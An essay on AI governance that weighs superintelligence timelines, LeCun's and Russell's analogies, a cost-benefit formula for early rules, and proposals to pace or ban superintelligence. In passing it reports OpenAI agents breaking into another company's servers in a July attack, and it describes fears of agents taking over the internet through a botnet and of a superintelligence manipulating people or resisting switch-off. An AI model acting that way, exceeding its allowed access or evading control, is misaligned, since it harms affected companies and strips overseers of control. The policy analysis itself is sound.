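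Some people who think superintelligence may be near have no product to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. METR worked at Anthropic without payment, as it had at OpenAI. The AI Futures Project campaigns for an international agreement to slow development, so it may find early dates more persuasive than it should. In February it moved its forecast for AGI later, which is evidence that it can resist this bias.

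### The range that remains

Superintelligence could arrive before 2030, but only if the acceleration at Anthropic is about as large as METR estimates, AI learns to do the parts of research that people still do, and shortages of computation and time are manageable. Each condition is plausible, but researchers have not established any of them. The AI Futures Project's dates depend on all three happening quickly.

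Superintelligence could also take several decades. LeCun may be right that language models lack something essential, or progress may slow once companies can no longer increase their spending on computation. In either case, a reasonable guess for AGI would be the late 2050s, roughly the middle of the Forecasting Research Institute's range, and superintelligence might come later or never.

Estimates of when superintelligence might arrive range from about 2028 to well after 2060. Evidence from 2026 makes the earlier dates more likely than they seemed a year before, because progress was faster than in most forecasts made outside the AI companies. The later dates remain possible, since people still make the most important contributions to training new models. The chance of superintelligence within ten years is high enough to take seriously, though too uncertain to state as a single number.

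## The step from distance to leaving research unregulated

Even if the later forecasts are right and superintelligence is still 30 or 40 years away, it does not follow that governments should leave AI research unregulated. That conclusion also assumes that rules written now would do little good, that governments will have time to write better ones later, and that research gives them no other reason to act in the meantime. The July attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence against the last assumption, since the agents that carried it out were far from superintelligent. The other two are harder to judge.

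### LeCun's jet engine

In June 2026 LeCun criticized the political scientist Francis Fukuyama for proposing an international treaty on AI, which LeCun compared to banning jet engines in 1920. He argued that nobody can write safety rules for a machine whose design is unknown. He had made a similar comparison while at Meta. According to 21st Century Chronicle, he said that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when turbojets did not yet exist and later became extremely reliable.

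LeCun is right that it is too early to write detailed rules for human-level AI. The maker of a new jet engine has to show that the casing will hold if a fan blade breaks off at full speed. No official could have written that test in 1920, and anyone who tried would probably have written rules for propellers. AI law already has a similar problem with compute thresholds, which became less accurate once developers found new ways to improve their models. If human-level AI turns out to need LeCun's world models, rules written for language models may fit it badly.

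But governments were already regulating aircraft in 1920. A convention signed in Paris in October 1919 required aircraft on international flights to have certificates of airworthiness and their pilots to have licences. Neither requirement depended on the type of engine. The 1944 convention that replaced the Paris one kept both, and they apply to jets today. Similarly, a rule that AI developers must isolate their agents during tests, or report an escape, would make sense however the agents are designed.

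Governments have even banned a machine before anyone built it. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that the Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited certain technologies in war, including poison gas and balloons. The declaration on balloons forbade dropping explosives from them "or by other new methods of a similar nature", so it covered bombers four years before the first aeroplane flew. But the ban expired after five years, Germany and France did not join when other countries renewed it in 1907, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War. Diplomats described the danger without knowing the design, but governments abandoned the ban once the machine looked useful. This history supports LeCun's doubts about treaties more than his claim about unknown designs.

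His comparison also leaves out how jets became reliable. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952. Two of them broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people, and investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue in the cabin. Later aircraft were safer because engineers had studied the wreckage. People can learn this way when an accident kills dozens, but relying on it is too dangerous when the first serious accident might leave no one able to correct the mistake. LeCun expects the early failures of advanced AI to be small because he expects progress to be gradual, so his case for waiting depends on that expectation as well as on the design being unknown.

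### Russell's asteroid

*Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, responds to Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. Russell argued that a distant danger can still need attention now, because the right time to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, since nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take to build.

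Russell also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. A better comparison, he writes, would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells another version of the point from the book, in which aliens email humanity to warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office.

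But an asteroid is an easier problem than superintelligence. Astronomers can calculate its path, and engineers know what a successful defence would look like. NASA tested one in 2022 by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which changed its orbit. AI researchers cannot test defences so directly against a system nobody has designed, which is again LeCun's objection.

Preparing for an asteroid also restricts nobody's research and mostly requires more of it. Russell's argument is therefore a better reason to fund safety research than to regulate AI research. Consistent with this, he wanted researchers to replace what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people give it, because people cannot specify an objective completely. He did not want to ban AI research. According to The Next Web, he said, "We don't know in advance which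 ideas and equations to ban," and doubted that anyone could enforce a ban.

Russell has since supported stronger measures. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists him among the endorsers of a 2026 call for Canada to negotiate an international prohibition on superintelligence. The two views are consistent, because a government could forbid a kind of system, or the training runs large enough to produce it, and still let people study any equation.

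### Collingridge's dilemma

LeCun and Russell each describe half of a problem that David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so much a part of life that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads. The commission could have acted on later problems, such as traffic and pollution, if it had foreseen them.

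The second half of the dilemma is worse when laws are slow to take effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later. Treaties can take longer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first atomic bombs.

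Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a reason to think some early action would have been wasted. He says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn how to control later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are useful for this work, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

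If he is right, the best time to slow down is after models are advanced enough to learn from and before they are too dangerous to control. That is plausible, but the same argument could justify postponing a slowdown again in 2029, when models will presumably be even more informative. The argument also served the interests of a young company that was trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2023.

Collingridge himself advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. A duty to report incidents is fairly easy to repeal, but a worldwide inspectorate would be harder to dismantle, and nobody can take back open weights once people have downloaded them. The dilemma is therefore a reason for both companies and governments to be cautious about irreversible actions.

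### When early rules are worth their cost

The disagreement becomes more exact if it is written as a comparison of costs and benefits. Early rules are worth having if

p × r × D > C

Here p is the chance that superintelligence arrives before later rules could take effect, D is the loss, r is the share of that loss that early rules would prevent, and C is the cost of those rules.

Suppose p is 5%, D is 1,000 and C is 3, with D and C in the same unit. The break-even value of r is C/(p × D), or 6%. Early rules that would prevent 10% of the loss have an expected benefit of 5, which is more than C, while rules that would prevent only 5% have an expected benefit of 2.5, which is less. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows that two people can agree about the danger and the date and still disagree about the rules because they expect different values of r.

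The claim that superintelligence is far off affects only p, and less than one might expect, because p depends on how much warning governments get compared with how long they need to make rules. Suppose superintelligence will arrive in exactly 30 years. If everyone can see it coming ten years ahead and rules take five years, p is zero. If the decisive discovery comes only two years before superintelligence, p is close to 100%, even though the forecast of 30 years was correct. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and 12 years later the United States exploded the first atomic bombs.

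| Term | Why early rules might not be worth it | Why they might be |
|---|---|---|
| p | LeCun: AI improves gradually, so there will be time to react | Russell: nobody knows how long preparation will take |
| r | LeCun: nobody can write good rules for an unknown design | Amodei: present models already show much of what can go wrong |
| D | Ng: the chance of extinction is tiny | Russell: sceptics have not explained why a superintelligence would stay under human control |
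| C | Ng: rules on technology slow useful work and threaten open models | Russell: a disaster would also destroy the benefits |

D is the size of a disaster multiplied by the chance that superintelligence would cause it. For example, a loss of 10,000 with a 10% chance gives a D of 1,000. Ng mainly disputes the chance.

CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* supports the sceptics with a list of predicted catastrophes that never happened, including the population bomb and peak oil. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of disaster. But no such list could include a prediction of extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to write it. People also prevented some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings, as governments did when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

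C includes the benefits that AI would have brought sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and some people will die in the same way if a rule slows medical research. Russell answers that accidents can delay benefits too. In the two decades from 1991, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. A sceptic could reply that public fear and heavy regulation caused much of that decline, which would make it an example of the harm done by too much caution.

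Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that a ban would stop open research in democracies and leave superintelligence to people who ignore the law. If that is right, r could be negative, because the rules would make a disaster more likely. The objection is much stronger against a ban that only some countries adopt than against a duty to report test results, which would hardly slow a law-abiding developer.

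The formula is misleading in several ways. One is that it can give almost any answer when D is huge. If D is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, early rules that cost 3 are worth having as long as r is above 0.006%, and nobody can tell whether a rule would prevent 0.006% of a disaster or none of it. People who put extinction into the formula should therefore spend most of their effort showing that a particular rule would work.

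The formula also counts only the benefits that concern superintelligence. A rule on isolating agents might prevent another attack like the one in July, so it could be worth its cost even if p were zero. The formula also treats early regulation as a single package, although governments can choose among rules that differ greatly in cost. The next table keeps D at 1,000 and uses invented values of r and C for four rules.

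| Rule | r | C | Benefit if p is 5% | Benefit if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report test results to the government | 1% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| License the largest training runs | 10% | 3 | 5 | 50 |
| Stop the largest training runs | 40% | 30 | 20 | 200 |
| Restrict papers on the theory of learning | 0.5% | 5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

With these numbers, only the decision to stop large training runs depends on the forecast. Reporting is worthwhile even when p is low, and it would also teach officials things that improve later rules, a benefit the formula omits. Hammond made much the same case for watching frontier laboratories. Restricting theoretical papers is not worthwhile at either value of p because, as Russell pointed out in 2019, nobody knows which ideas to restrict. The best argument for leaving basic research alone is therefore that restricting it would prevent very little, which would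 hold even if superintelligence were five years away.

### Saving caution for superintelligence

A more moderate view is that superintelligence will need strict rules, but only when it is near. The clearest example is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and the company's then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and limit how companies deployed them. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects could develop models without licences or audits, because the risks of existing systems seemed similar to those of other internet technologies.

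OpenAI thought AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, so its position did not depend on superintelligence being far off. It wanted inspectors to examine projects before they produced a superintelligence, and it raised the possibility of a limit on how fast capabilities could grow each year. It opposed stopping development altogether, which it said would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

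Its judgement about ordinary systems has not held up well. Three years later, OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's servers. Amodei worries that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs a rival company, and nobody can check his prediction in advance. But a system that did a tenth of that damage would still be well short of superintelligence, and a rule that applied only to superintelligence would not cover it.

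Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes a milder version of the same view, advising policymakers to spend most of their time on urgent risks for now but to understand the existential threat as AI approaches human abilities. This is sensible advice about where officials should direct their attention, if they can tell when AI is approaching that point.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that if a malevolent and all-powerful computer would be dangerous, people should simply not build one. Swoboda and colleagues treat this as part of a wider argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could threaten it. According to this argument, people would have to build the system, give it resources, automate the economy and let it near dangerous weapons, and they could stop at any of these points or switch the system off.

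Most of these checkpoints come after the superintelligence exists, when it might manipulate people or break into systems to get what it has not been given. Russell adds that switching it off would be no easier than putting stones on the right squares to beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players. The most promising checkpoint comes before anyone builds the system, but it works only if developers recognize that they are about to build it and agree to stop.

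Recognizing it could be difficult, because some abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow, and the tools researchers use to look inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. A company that expects to profit from its next model also has a reason to interpret unclear evidence in its favour. Swoboda and colleagues note that no laboratory joined the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023, although much less money was at stake then.

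Even a legal definition of superintelligence is hard to write. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet people still control what happens to chimpanzees. His reply is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence cannot be dangerous, but it does not help an official decide whether a model that is better than people at mathematics and worse at managing a hospital meets the legal definition.

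The delay between noticing a capability and enforcing a rule also matters. METR's measure of the longest tasks that models can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year. Suppose the trigger for regulation is set at tasks that take a person one week, and officials need 18 months to confirm that a model has reached it and bring the rules into force. If the trend continues, models will by then be completing tasks that take a person about 32 weeks (10^1.5 ≈ 32), so the trigger would have to be set far below the level that officials fear.

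Legislators could shorten the delay by passing rules in advance that apply automatically when a model reaches the trigger. Anthropic already has a similar company policy that adds safeguards as models reach set levels of capability, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Even so, METR could say only that the company's July models had "plausibly" crossed one of its early-warning thresholds, and METR had far better access than most officials would. A government could handle this uncertainty by requiring developers to test regularly and treating an unclear result as a reason for more safeguards. But that would mean regulating development now, even if the strictest rules came later.

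### Proposals to slow or ban superintelligence

The mildest recent proposal is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies. Its signatories include Amodei, Sutskever and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace "automated AI development". The proposal would not itself restrict research, training or release. Governments could later use the tools to slow training, or to limit how companies use AI to design its successors. Sutskever warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

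Pacing AI development is different from pausing it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine. Zvi thinks most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want it to, and object only to the extreme speeds that automated research might bring.

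Amodei's September essay goes further and proposes slowing development itself. Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company and check its training methods as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe and have the evaluators confirm it. This would delay releases and some research inside frontier companies, but it would not affect university research. Amodei had asked for less in June, when *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued for government power over deployment, according to Outlook India. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

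Elon Musk endorsed the September essay but interpreted it more narrowly. According to Outlook India, he thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could choose not to release what they had developed. Withholding releases would not have prevented the July attack, which came from models OpenAI had not released. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance.

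The Future of Life Institute organized the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It sets no threshold and does not say when development begins, so it could be read as forbidding only a training run that was going to produce a superintelligence, or also the research leading up to that run. The narrow reading is hard to enforce because nobody knows beforehand which run will produce a superintelligence, so anyone who turns the statement into law will be tempted to adopt the broad reading.

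Treaty proposals show how broad such a ban can become. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would limit the computation used in training, which leaves theoretical research alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) would cap training, track AI chips and prohibit some research, including work that advances towards superintelligence and work that would make the treaty harder to verify. A paper on how to train powerful models with far fewer chips could be prohibited on both grounds, even if it came from academics with no product in mind. Mindplex's complaint about stifling open research therefore applies much more clearly to this treaty than to the October statement. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient today, but that new methods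 could weaken it and that the political will for it does not exist yet.

Some politicians want to act without waiting for a treaty. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September on bills in the United States and Britain. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would make companies suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) reports that the suspension would be triggered at 10^25 training operations and that the maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison. The AI Act uses the same compute threshold for its extra duties, so the suspension would affect ordinary commercial models.

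TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* says Sanders's bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or that could threaten humanity. The second criterion could include a fairly limited model that helps people make biological weapons. Regulators would also have to decide how many functions count as "most". Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

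| Proposal | Restricts basic research? | Restricts training? | Restricts release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No | Not by itself | No |
| Amodei's September essay | Only inside frontier companies | Slows it | Delays it |
| Musk's version | No | No | Yes, if companies choose |
| Hendrycks's pause | No | Stops the largest runs | Not for existing models |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Unclear | Yes, for superintelligence | Yes, since nobody could build one |
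| Sanders and Casar's bill | Not directly | Yes, above 10^25 operations | Probably, for new models |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Yes, some | Yes, above set limits | Mainly through the limits on training |

Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should not wait for another warning shot. For someone who thinks superintelligence is 40 years away, that risk is little reason to accept the disruption of the Sanders bill's suspension. But the same person could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, because developing the tools for a slowdown is much less disruptive than using them, and governments that have the tools can wait longer before deciding whether to use them.
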